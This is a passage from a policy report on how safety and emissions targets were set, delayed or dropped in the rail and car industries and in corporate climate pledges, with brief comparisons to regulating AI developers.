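In March 2001 a joint inquiry into the two crashes, led by Lord Cullen and John Uff, reported on train protection. According to Brightmine's summary, it found little evidence of long-term planning in the decisions of the previous 20 years. The inquiry supported TPWS for the time being but wanted the government to require full ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h, according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. This was Britain's second proposed deadline for ATP, and it also failed. A rail industry report in 2002 put the cost of the faster timetable at £75 million per life saved, and the government accepted its advice.

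The figure was so high because TPWS would already have prevented most of the deaths. The industry also argued that the faster timetable would cause more deaths by pushing passengers onto the roads. Evans and a colleague later modelled this effect for a similar safety measure and found it would be small. *Train Protection*, a review published by the Health and Safety Executive, agreed with the industry that the inquiry's timetable was inappropriate but found serious errors in the industry's economic analysis. *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, a page from the rail regulator, describes some of the additional TPWS equipment as an interim measure meant to last until 2009 at the latest. The regulator expects the equipment to stay in use for many more years.

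### Whether Britain was right

On the government's own figures, ATP would clearly have cost more than its safety benefits were worth. The estimate of deaths averted, spread evenly over 20 years, was a little over three a year. To cover its cost at the official value of a life, ATP would have had to prevent nearly sixty a year. The crashes at Southall and Ladbroke Grove killed 38 people in the roughly eight years between the decision against ATP and the completion of TPWS. That is nearly five a year, before counting injuries or smaller crashes, so the estimate was too low for those years, but by far less than the factor of 18 needed to justify ATP's cost. Evans found no fatal accidents of the kind that ATP prevents between the completion of TPWS and early 2012.

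Riddington and colleagues, who had worked for the joint inquiry, disputed the figures. British Rail's analysis left out catastrophes. British Rail noted in its report that the worst accident ATP could have prevented had killed seven people, at Paisley in 1979, and that one ten times worse was easy to imagine, but it saw no ready way to put a number on it. Riddington and colleagues also thought that the analysis valued a life too low, since passengers can do nothing to protect themselves, and that its discount rate of 8 percent was too high. They preferred 3 percent.

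To include catastrophes, they simulated ATP on the line from Paddington to Didcot, which runs through both crash sites. The computer drew a random number of accidents for each of 25 years and gave each accident a severity based on 480 past or estimated accidents, only one of which fell in the worst class, equivalent to 25 to 50 deaths. It then compared the losses with the cost of ATP, and repeated the whole exercise 1,000 times. On the assumptions that they considered most likely, including £2.5 million for a life, the benefits exceeded the costs in 48 percent of the runs. The average result was a gain of £10.8 million, because a few runs contained a disaster. (Their abstract puts the share above 50 percent, which holds only on more favourable assumptions.)

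The result depends mostly on the assumptions. With an 8 percent discount rate and a value of £1 million per life, the same model gives an average loss of £6.4 million. The simulation is useful for showing how widely the results could vary, but it did not cause the change in the answer, since an ordinary cost-benefit analysis also uses the average.

Changing those assumptions does less to help the case for ATP on the whole network. If each death averted is worth £3.22 million (the figure that Riddington and colleagues say the safety regulator later used), the discount rate is 3 percent and the equipment lasts 25 years, the benefits come to only about half of the £482 million cost. Evans adds that this cost estimate now looks too low. Even at £482 million, catastrophes would have to double the remaining benefits to close the gap.

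The better criticism is that the government had options between fitting ATP to the whole network and fitting it to almost none. In July 1995 the opposition MP Michael Meacher told the Commons that ATP on the busiest 30 percent of the network would cover 80 percent of passenger miles (Hansard, 1995). He claimed that it could have saved dozens of lives in five years, which looks too high. But if his traffic figures are right, the busy lines would have given much better value per pound. Mawhinney had accepted that ATP might be justified on parts of the network. The government could have kept a smaller target with a date. Instead it asked Railtrack for a strategy, and passengers waited until 2003 for the substitute.

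Between 1989 and 1995, the government learned from the pilots what ATP would realistically cost, which nobody knew when British Rail accepted Hidden's report. But British Rail could have found out from existing accident records, before it made its promise, that ATP would prevent few deaths.

### The American mandate

American regulators had also considered their version of train protection, positive train control (PTC), for years and rejected it as poor value for money. Two crashes led Congress to require it. In 2005 a collision at Graniteville, South Carolina, released toxic gas and killed nine people. In September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25. The next month Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which gave railways until the end of 2015 to install PTC on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic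 chemicals.

The Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, then estimated the costs and benefits, and the result was even worse than the British one. The table uses Evans's figures for all three systems, and the cost per death averted is calculated from them in the same way as the £14 million.

| | British ATP | British TPWS | US PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482m | £550m | $13,205m |
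| Value of deaths and injuries prevented | £25m | £59m | $473m |
| Value of damage and disruption prevented | £32m | £40m | $201m |
| Benefit per pound or dollar spent | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Official value of preventing a death | £0.784m | £1.25m | $6m |
| Net cost per death averted | £14m | £11m | $165m |
| Multiple of the official value | 18 | 9 | 28 |
| Installed across the required network | No | Yes | Yes |

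The years and discount rates differ, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the gap between 18 and 28 is big enough to rule out the explanation that America persisted because its equipment was better value. The regulator said that Congress had known the benefits were small and had "in effect set its own value on PTC".

Well before 2015 the railways warned that they could not meet the deadline. They had to develop equipment that would work on one another's lines, obtain radio frequencies and put up thousands of antennas. As the deadline approached, several freight companies said that on 1 January 2016 they would stop allowing passenger trains and toxic chemicals on the affected lines rather than break the law. That would have closed many commuter services. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that had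 installed their equipment and met other milestones. On 29 December 2020 the regulator announced that PTC was running on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of required routes.

### Whether the law made the difference

Congress passed a law requiring train protection, while Parliament did not require full ATP. This difference may explain the result, and if so it would encourage anyone drafting legal duties for AI developers, but the two countries also differed in other ways.

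The state of the technology can't explain why PTC was completed and British Rail's programme wasn't, because British Rail's technology was closer to ready. Its pilot schemes had worked by 1994. In 2008 the American railways still had to develop much of what the law required, as car makers have had to do under some exhaust rules, and this delayed PTC but didn't stop it.

Who had to pay is a more serious rival explanation. British Rail depended on the government for funds, so the minister who could cancel ATP would also save money by doing so. Private freight companies paid most of the American bill, so members of Congress could insist on PTC without finding the $13 billion themselves. TPWS doesn't fit this explanation well, though. Evans thinks British taxpayers bore most of its cost, yet the government still made it compulsory.

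Public anger after crashes clearly helped to start all these programmes, but it did not keep them going. Ladbroke Grove caused an outcry and led an inquiry to recommend a new ATP deadline, which the government then dropped. In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed on a curve in Philadelphia at twice the speed limit, killing eight people. PTC would have prevented the accident, but Congress still extended the PTC deadline five months later. In 2008, by contrast, Congress had acted within weeks of Chatsworth, while the public was still angry, and made PTC a legal requirement.

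The structure of the railways also mattered. ATP needs equipment on both the track and the trains, and privatisation in Britain put track and trains under different companies. Thames Trains could decide whether to fit ATP to its trains, even on a line where other trains used it. The big American freight companies, by contrast, own most of their track as well as their locomotives. But British Rail also owned both in 1989, and it had made little progress on ATP by the time privatisation began.

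The best evidence that a legal requirement helps comes from within Britain, where the same government and industry dropped ATP, which no statute required, but finished the legally required Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). But TPWS was also simpler, and Railtrack chose to adopt it in the same year that the regulations appeared, so the regulations may have required little beyond what the industry was already willing to do.

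The railways in America were plainly unwilling, and the law had a visible effect there. Mawhinney could end the British target with a written answer to Parliament, but the American railways had to ask Congress for more time, which it granted with conditions.

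## Car industry case histories: exhaust limits and electric cars

Two of the best-known technology targets are American rules for carmakers. In 1970 Congress gave the industry about five years to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by roughly 90 percent, and in 1990 California ordered it to start selling electric cars by 1998. European carmakers set their own target in 1998, promising to cut the carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars by a quarter in ten years. The industry met none of the three on time. The American exhaust limits took effect several years late, California's electric cars almost disappeared for a decade, and a law replaced the European promise.

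### Ninety percent by 1975

The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited three pollutants in car exhaust. Hydrocarbons, which are mostly unburnt fuel, react with nitrogen oxides in sunlight to form smog, and carbon monoxide is poisonous. *Milestones*, a timeline from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the limits as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile by 1975, and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile by 1976. A car had to stay within these limits for 50,000 miles.

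Congress knew that no carmaker could mass-produce such a car in 1970. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls the act probably the most famous technology-forcing law in American history. Earlier federal limits had required only what existing technology could achieve, which gave companies little reason to improve it. Congress also had reason to distrust the carmakers, since the Justice Department had sued the four largest in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls, a case the companies settled. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a campaigners' collection of industry predictions, quotes Lee Iacocca of Ford warning that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

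The act let the head of the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year, but only if the delay was essential to the public interest, the company had tried in good faith to meet them, the company had shown that the technology was not available, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences had not indicated that it was.

The most promising technology was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe that contains a honeycomb or pellets coated with metals such as platinum. As exhaust passes over the metal, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. Lead ruins the coating, so EPA also had to make oil companies sell almost lead-free petrol by July 1974. Converters lose efficiency with use, and in 1972 nobody knew how fast.

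### International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus

Volvo, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester, a truck maker, applied for the suspension in the spring of 1972. EPA had data on 500 test cars, and only one had met the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits. No car had covered 50,000 miles with a complete 1975 system. William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, still refused the suspension because his staff predicted that the big companies could comply in time.

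For this prediction, EPA estimated a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. The National Academy used a factor of 2.5, so a car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles would emit 0.75 grams at 50,000, almost twice the limit. For Ford's cars EPA used 0.8, so the same car would get cleaner with age and emit 0.24 grams. EPA had assumed that owners would replace the converter once, which may account for part of the difference, but it never explained why there should be no deterioration at all. General Motors had hardly tested the best type of converter, so EPA combined the raw exhaust of a General Motors car with the performance of converters fitted mostly to Fords. The forecast for the three biggest companies therefore depended on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

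Four of the companies sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, sent the decision back to EPA (*International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*). Judge Harold Leventhal agreed that EPA could rely on a forecast, since engineers would keep improving the technology until production began. The companies had to produce evidence that they could not comply, and their test results were sufficient. EPA then had to show that its more optimistic forecast was reliable, and it had not done so.

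How reliable a forecast must be depends on the harm it would do if wrong, and EPA and the court disagreed about that harm. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that wrongly refusing a suspension was easier to correct than wrongly granting one. If nobody could meet the limits in 1975, EPA could relax them, but it could hardly tighten them again after companies had relied on a suspension. Leventhal answered that relaxing the limits at the last minute would penalize Ford, which was ahead of General Motors. Ford would have equipped its factories for the strict limits, and would then have to sell cars that performed worse than those of General Motors, whose failure had led EPA to relax them. He thought a needless suspension would do little harm by comparison, because 1974 cars already emitted 80 percent less hydrocarbons and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. He also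 thought the government would never really shut down an industry that supported one in seven American jobs.

His point about Ford applies to any technology-forcing rule. If companies expect the regulator to relax the rule for the slowest of them, none has much reason to get ahead of the others.

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on 11 April 1973, but his decision, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), still set interim limits for 1975. These halved the hydrocarbons and almost halved the carbon monoxide that cars could emit. In California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, the limits were strict enough to require converters on every car. All the manufacturers would therefore learn to mass-produce converters, but a faulty batch could not stop the whole industry.

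| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled car | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit in California, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Limit in the 1970 act | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Original deadline | 1975 | 1975 | 1976 |
| Model year when the limit took effect nationally | 1980 | 1981 | 1994–96 |

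### The later delays

Leventhal had stressed that his ruling did not support any further suspension. Congress nevertheless postponed the limits again in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. EPA granted another year in March 1975 because of fears that converters gave off sulphuric acid. In June a White House (1975) paper cited fuel economy and potential health risks from converters as reasons to relax the limits, and President Ford favoured keeping the limits already in force for five more years. By August 1977 carmakers were about to build 1978 models that would break the law. Congress postponed the deadlines once more, much as it later did for positive train control, and weakened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams to 1.0.

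The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late, with waivers for some models after that. The original limit for nitrogen oxides did not take effect until the mid-1990s. By 1981 most new cars had a three-way converter, which also breaks down nitrogen oxides but works only if a sensor and a computer keep the mix of air and fuel within a narrow range. Carmakers had no such system ready for mass production in 1970, so the original deadline for all three pollutants was probably too early.

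Even so, the industry's claims were not necessarily accurate. In March 1973 General Motors told EPA that a limited introduction of converters was feasible for 1975. It then put them on nearly all its 1975 cars nationwide, partly because a converter let its engineers tune the engine for better fuel economy. *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* (Carlson, 2026) credits the converter with making possible a 99 percent fall in emissions from new cars since 1970.

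### California's electric cars

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, ordered the seven largest carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions, which in practice meant battery cars. These cars had to make up 2 percent of their California sales in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. The Board admitted it did not know when the technology would be ready and promised to review the rule every two years.

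For the review before the 1998 deadline, the Board hired four battery experts. They visited nine battery manufacturers, took written evidence from eleven other developers and spoke to the carmakers. The California Air Resources Board's *Notice of Public Hearing to Consider Amendments to the Zero-Emission Vehicle Requirements* (1996) summarises their findings. Lead-acid batteries would be available in 1998 but would give cars a short range. Better batteries, such as nickel-metal hydride, could take a car more than 100 miles, and manufacturers could make small numbers of them by 1998. If nothing went wrong, cars with these batteries could go into commercial production in 2000 or 2001.

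In March 1996 the California Air Resources Board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10 percent for 2003. Its *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* gives the main reason as fear of a failed launch, in which early cars with a short range and batteries that soon wore out might put other buyers off electric cars for years. The carmakers had told the Board in confidence that they could build more than 14,000 electric cars a year from 1998. The Board's staff estimated that the 5 percent requirement would mean about 50,000 cars in 2001, so the 2 percent requirement for 1998 would have meant roughly 20,000. The carmakers could therefore build about 70 percent of the first target, although this doesn't show how many cars they could have sold.

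In return, the seven companies signed binding contracts to put up to 3,750 cars with advanced batteries on the road and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide from 2001, according to *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*, the California Air Resources Board's press release announcing the decision. The companies would owe heavy damages if they broke the contracts, and the Board could bring back the 2 percent requirement. The Board also assured Californians in the press release that the state would have more than 800,000 electric vehicles by 2010, but it had a few thousand that year.

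Batteries did not improve as fast as the experts had hoped, and the Board kept rewriting the rule. In 1998 it let carmakers earn partial credit for extremely clean petrol cars. In 2000 it considered lowering the 2003 requirement to 2 percent. Its officials called battery cars the most expensive and least practical way to cut smog, according to *California Considers Proposal to Decrease ZEV Mandate* (Shepard, 2000). The Board adopted a new version in 2001, but carmakers sued and a federal judge blocked it. In 2003 the Board rewrote the rule again, letting the large companies meet most of the requirement with hybrids and clean petrol cars if together they also built 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008.

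The rule failed completely when judged by its first deadlines, but many people credit it with starting the modern electric car. The battery experts concluded that it had substantially accelerated investment in batteries, though much of their evidence came from companies that stood to profit from it. Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) suggests that the rule may have prompted General Motors to build the EV1, an electric car it leased to about a thousand drivers from 1996. But General Motors had already shown the prototype in January 1990, which helped persuade the Board that such a rule was possible. The credits had a clearer effect. Carmakers that sold too few electric cars could buy credits from those that sold more, and in early 2013 Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, which was much smaller than its income from selling these credits.

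### California's 2035 rule

In 2022 the Board adopted a much larger target, requiring zero-emission cars, including some plug-in hybrids, to make up 35 percent of sales in the 2026 model year and 100 percent in 2035. By 2022 lithium-ion batteries had solved most of the range problem. Roughly a quarter of new cars sold in the state in 2024 were electric, and the main threat to the rule has been legal.

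Federal law bars states from setting their own exhaust limits, but EPA must waive the bar for California unless one of three narrow exceptions applies. EPA granted the waiver for the 2035 rule in December 2024. In May 2025 Congress voted to cancel it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each house overturn recent federal regulations. Congress's auditors and the Senate parliamentarian had said that a waiver is not a regulation. President Trump signed the resolution on 12 June 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day. Without the waiver, California cannot enforce the rule.

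A year later EPA sent Congress four more waivers, some dating back to 2009. California sued again, and on 2 September 2026 a federal court ordered EPA to treat these waivers as individual orders, which Congress cannot cancel in this way. As Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* (2026) explains, EPA had described them as orders when it granted them. The injunction is temporary and does not revive the 2035 rule. It lends some support to California's argument in the older case, but Congress has already voted in that case, and judges are more reluctant to overturn an act of Congress than an agency's decision.

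### Europe's voluntary promise

To avoid regulation, the European carmakers' association promised in 1998 that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from about 186 in 1995. The promise carried no penalty, but the European Commission had said it would propose a law if the industry fell short. Emissions fell quickly at first and then more slowly, as buyers chose heavier and more powerful cars. Early in 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry would miss the target and announced that it would propose a law. The average new car sold in the EU in 2008 emitted about 154 grams per kilometre, so the industry had made about 70 percent of the promised cut.

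The law, adopted in 2009, set an average of 130 grams by 2015 and gave each manufacturer its own limit based on the weight of its cars. It also set fines, which from 2019 were €95 per gram over the limit for each car sold. At that rate, a company that sells a million cars a year and exceeds its limit by two grams owes €190 million. The industry got below 130 grams in 2013, two years early, and reached about 120 in 2015. Average emissions fell by nearly 5 grams a year under the law, compared with about 2.5 under the promise.

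The fall in official emissions is weaker evidence for binding rules than it looks, because the figures came from a laboratory test and carmakers became very good at getting low results on it. They could, for instance, use specially prepared cars and favourable temperatures. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with fuel consumption on the road and found that actual emissions were about 9 percent higher than official ones in 2001 and about 42 percent higher in 2015. Official emissions fell by about 30 percent between those years, but on these figures actual emissions fell by less than 10 percent. The fines gave companies a stronger reason both to build efficient cars and to exploit the test. The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017.

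### The EU's 2035 target

EU law requires new cars to emit 100 percent less carbon dioxide in 2035 than in 2021, which effectively ends the sale of new petrol and diesel cars. In December 2025 the Commission proposed lowering the figure to 90 percent, with carmakers offsetting the rest through low-carbon steel and cleaner fuels. In early November 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 for 87.5 percent, with credits for European low-carbon steel making up as much as another 7.5 points, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026).

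A cut of 87.5 percent would allow petrol cars to make up one in eight sales in 2035, if they emitted as much as the average new car of 2021. France and Germany want a 90 percent cut without offsets for the remaining 10 percent, according to Sur in English's *France and Germany join forces to save combustion engines beyond 2035*. The 100 percent target remains law until the full Parliament votes and then agrees a text with the member states. Mediafax's *Mașinile pe benzină și motorină, salvate după 2035* (2026) dates the vote to 23 November, while Fakti's *The ban on internal combustion engines may be postponed* (2026) puts it in December.

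If the EU lowers the target, it will do so nine years before the deadline. Carmakers will then have more time to adjust than Ford would have had in 1974, but companies that invested early in electric cars will still lose part of their advantage.

### What a missed target can achieve

A partial cut in exhaust still makes the air cleaner. The interim limits of 1975 were about 83 percent below the emissions of an uncontrolled car, and the limits Congress had demanded were about 95 percent below, so a company that missed the target by a wide margin could still deliver most of the benefit. Partial progress on electric cars brought less benefit in 1998, because a car that can't travel as far as buyers need may not sell at all.

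The targets did not necessarily cause these gains. Cars would have become somewhat cleaner without the Clean Air Act, and high fuel prices after 2008 would have encouraged Europeans to buy efficient cars under any rule. The American case is the most convincing evidence that a target made a difference, since carmakers had little other reason to fit catalytic converters. Buyers save money on fuel by choosing an efficient car, but they gain almost nothing from their own car's clean exhaust.

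A target's lasting effect also depends on what the company builds to meet it. By 1977 Congress could delay the exhaust limits without losing the factories that made catalytic converters or the pumps that sold unleaded petrol. General Motors, by contrast, took back its electric cars when the leases ended and crushed most of them.

### Claims of infeasibility

A carmaker knows far better than any regulator what a cleaner car would cost, and it gains from exaggerating that cost. AI developers have a similar advantage over governments, since they run most of the tests on their own models and know what their safeguards cost. A company may also sincerely believe that it cannot meet a target when it has never spent serious money trying.

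Regulators can check carmakers' claims with suppliers, but suppliers want to sell their products and tend to exaggerate in the other direction. EPA used its legal powers to demand test results from converter manufacturers, and California's experts went to the battery companies. The estimates presented at California's 1995 hearings were almost impossible to reconcile. Carmakers' research put demand for electric cars below 1 percent of sales, while a University of California study found enough buyers for the 5 percent stage. One consultancy said the rule would cost the state $20 billion by 2010, and another thought it might save money.

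Competitors often give better evidence of whether a strict rule can be met, because a company that can meet it gains when its rivals cannot. In 1973 Honda and Toyo Kogyo, which made Mazda cars, were planning to sell cars with new types of engine that needed no converter and could be even cleaner. Their plans made it hard to argue that the limits were impossible to meet, though they did not prove that General Motors could convert its whole range in two years. Such evidence is available only if companies compete, and the Justice Department's 1969 lawsuit alleged that carmakers had agreed not to. It also disappears if the regulator regularly rescues the slowest company.

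Regulators can also examine the methods behind a claim. Chief Judge David Bazelon, who agreed with the result in *International Harvester*, wrote that he did not know enough about deterioration factors to say whether EPA's statistics were valid. He would have required EPA to let the companies challenge its methods before it decided, with a limited right to question witnesses. The same questioning could expose weak assumptions in the companies' evidence, but it takes time, and EPA had only 60 days.

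A trial on part of the market gives better evidence than any hearing. Because Ruckelshaus required converters in California, EPA would know by 1976 how they performed on hundreds of thousands of ordinary cars. California's contracts for 3,750 electric cars served the same purpose on a smaller scale. A regulator can also obtain companies' production plans and compare them with their public statements, as the Board did. But it must then decide how far to trust figures that outsiders cannot check.

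The European fines partly avoid the problem, because the regulator doesn't need to know each company's costs. A company that can remove a gram for less than €95 a car saves money by doing so, and a company that can't do so pays the fine and stays in business. The regulator can then see from the payments which companies found the limit too expensive. A fine suits carbon dioxide because an extra gram from one car does very little harm and another company can make up for it. It is much less suitable where a single violation could kill many people.

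## Large samples: how often targets are met, missed or dropped

Of 1,041 companies with a 2020 target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, 633 reported that they had met it, 88 missed it and 320 stopped reporting on it before the outcome was known. Jiang, Kim and Lu followed these targets through a decade of company reports in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*. Unlike the case histories, a sample like this can show how often targets fail, because it includes the ones that companies no longer mention.

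### How the emissions targets ended

The data come from CDP, a nonprofit that asks companies about their emissions every year. Companies report the size and end date of each target and how much of it they have achieved. Jiang and colleagues kept the targets that ended in 2020, ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of either a company's direct emissions or those from the energy it buys. The average target was a 24 percent cut.

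A target counted as met if the company's last report on it gave progress of 100 percent or called it achieved. It counted as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 but had not reached 100 percent, and as "disappeared" if the last report came before 2021 and showed less than 100 percent.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Outcome covered by the press |
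|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | 0 | 0 |

The researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming companies whose targets disappeared, but Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives Finnair as an example. In 2017 the airline announced that by 2020 it would cut its carbon emissions, relative to how much it flew, by about 17 percent from the 2013 level. When 2020 came, its financial statements did not mention this target. Finnair had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. An investor would have seen the airline becoming more ambitious without learning whether it had met its first target.

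Jiang and colleagues think that some of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared quietly removed targets they expected to miss, while others replaced theirs with tougher ones. As a group, the 320 cut emissions about as much as the companies that met their targets, although more of them had been behind schedule in earlier years. Of the 320, 117 had absolute targets, which limit total tons of emissions rather than tons per unit of output. The researchers checked these targets against the emissions the companies reported for 2020 and found that 63 percent would have missed. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 percent happened in 2020.

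Of the 721 companies that reported an outcome, 12 percent failed. If the 63 percent failure rate holds for all 320 companies that did not report one, about 200 more failed, and the failure rate for the whole sample is about 28 percent. This estimate is rough because companies with intensity targets may have done better or worse. On these figures, unreported failures outnumber reported ones by more than two to one.

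The coding also favours the companies in two ways. A company that met one target counts as successful even if another target disappeared. The researchers left out companies that had stopped answering CDP, because they thought outside business events were probably responsible. They did check that companies claiming success had made larger cuts through measures such as energy efficiency than companies admitting failure, but those figures are self-reported too.

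In countries that require companies to disclose environmental information, about 34 percent of targets disappeared, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. Companies under scrutiny may find it less embarrassing to drop a target than to miss it. Or companies elsewhere may have claimed successes that stricter reporting would have shown to be false. In the energy industry, only two companies admitted failure, while 39 percent stopped mentioning their targets.

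### Whether the targets were easy

A success rate of 61 percent means little if companies promised only what they were going to do anyway. Jiang and colleagues found no link between the ambition of a target and its failure, which weakens the excuse that companies failed because they aimed too high. But they could have found the same thing if every company had chosen a target it could easily reach. To measure difficulty, they would have needed an estimate of what each company would have emitted without a target, which they did not have.

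Some signs suggest that many targets were undemanding. Success was most common in health care, finance, property and information technology, which emit relatively little, and least common in materials and energy. Companies could also count emission cuts made before they announced a target. Finnair announced its target in 2017 but measured from 2013, so more than half of the period had already passed. The rule that a target must run for more than three years doesn't exclude such cases, because the researchers counted from the baseline year rather than the announcement. The pandemic probably also helped, since companies that produced less in 2020 emitted less.

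On the other hand, these companies had volunteered for targets and already had better environmental records than others that report to CDP. They may have met their targets because they were unusually committed, in which case the 61 percent would be too high for companies in general.

### Credit for the promise, silence about the result

Companies seldom admitted failure outside the CDP questionnaire. Jiang and colleagues found annual sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed. Companies acknowledged the shortfall in only 26 of these reports, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed". Journalists covered three of the failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, all of which had admitted them in their own reports.

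The researchers then looked for penalties by comparing companies that missed their targets with companies that met them. They found no significant reaction in share prices in the three days around the release of the results. Companies that missed also saw no significant fall in press sentiment or in their environmental scores from two rating agencies, and no significant rise in environmental proposals from shareholders. There were only 88 failures, so a small penalty could have gone undetected. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell by 5.8 and 4.2 percent, after adjusting for the market, in the days around articles that mentioned the failure in the headline. Two cases are weak evidence, but if the press picks up only the failures that companies admit, any penalty falls on companies that are honest about missing their targets.

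Announcing a target, by contrast, improved a company's reputation. The press covered the announcements of 89 companies, and on average both press sentiment and environmental scores improved significantly afterwards. Companies that missed their targets did not measurably lose this benefit. Companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, as one would expect if they had noticed that others were not penalized for missing theirs.

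Investors may respond less favourably to targets than rating agencies do. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, identified 2,417 announcements and found that share prices fell in response. Prices fell further for companies whose disclosures were more credible, and the companies with larger falls went on to cut their emissions more. Investors apparently expected serious promises to cost companies money and reacted less to others. Managers may still announce targets because part of their pay depends on environmental goals or because they expect regulation later.

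### Responsible Care

CDP's data can show whether companies met their targets but not whether promising changed what they did. Testing that requires a comparison with similar companies that made no promise, and the American chemical industry has some. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to join. They accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices. For instance, they had to keep reducing their waste but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

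King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996. American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, so King and Lenox did not have to rely on the association's figures. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and counted a plant that released more as dirty for its type. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. 130 of these companies were taking part in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

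Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of the programme, and members then cleaned up more slowly than non-members. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept to their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to improve non-members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them.

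The study does not claim that Responsible Care made companies worse. The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant after allowing for permanent differences between companies. That test depends on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly than others, which would make them look dirtier.

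A harder problem is that companies chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* explains that this could bias the comparison in either direction. Some companies may join because they want help reducing pollution, and others because they were about to reduce it anyway. The researchers therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The method fails if Dow brings cleaner techniques from one plant to the other.

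In this early version, members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee any more than equivalent plants did, and some calculations showed a relative increase of 7 to 9 percent in toxic air pollution. The published article, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimates that membership increased total toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. The estimates differ too much between versions for the exact figure to be reliable, but neither version gives any sign that the programme reduced pollution on average.

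Responsible Care appears to have done better at preventing accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that it prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. Companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents, which destroy equipment and make the news, whereas routine emissions cost them much less.

Critics often pointed out that nobody checked on the programme's members, and from 2005 members needed certification from an outside body. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that gives his work with Lenox some credit for helping the programme achieve its promise. However, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect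 on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Auditing a company's compliance with a code won't make the company pollute less if the code sets no limit on pollution.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up to inspect one another's plants. The institute has twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators also faced less competition than chemical companies, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain their better record.

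### Large projects and weapon programmes

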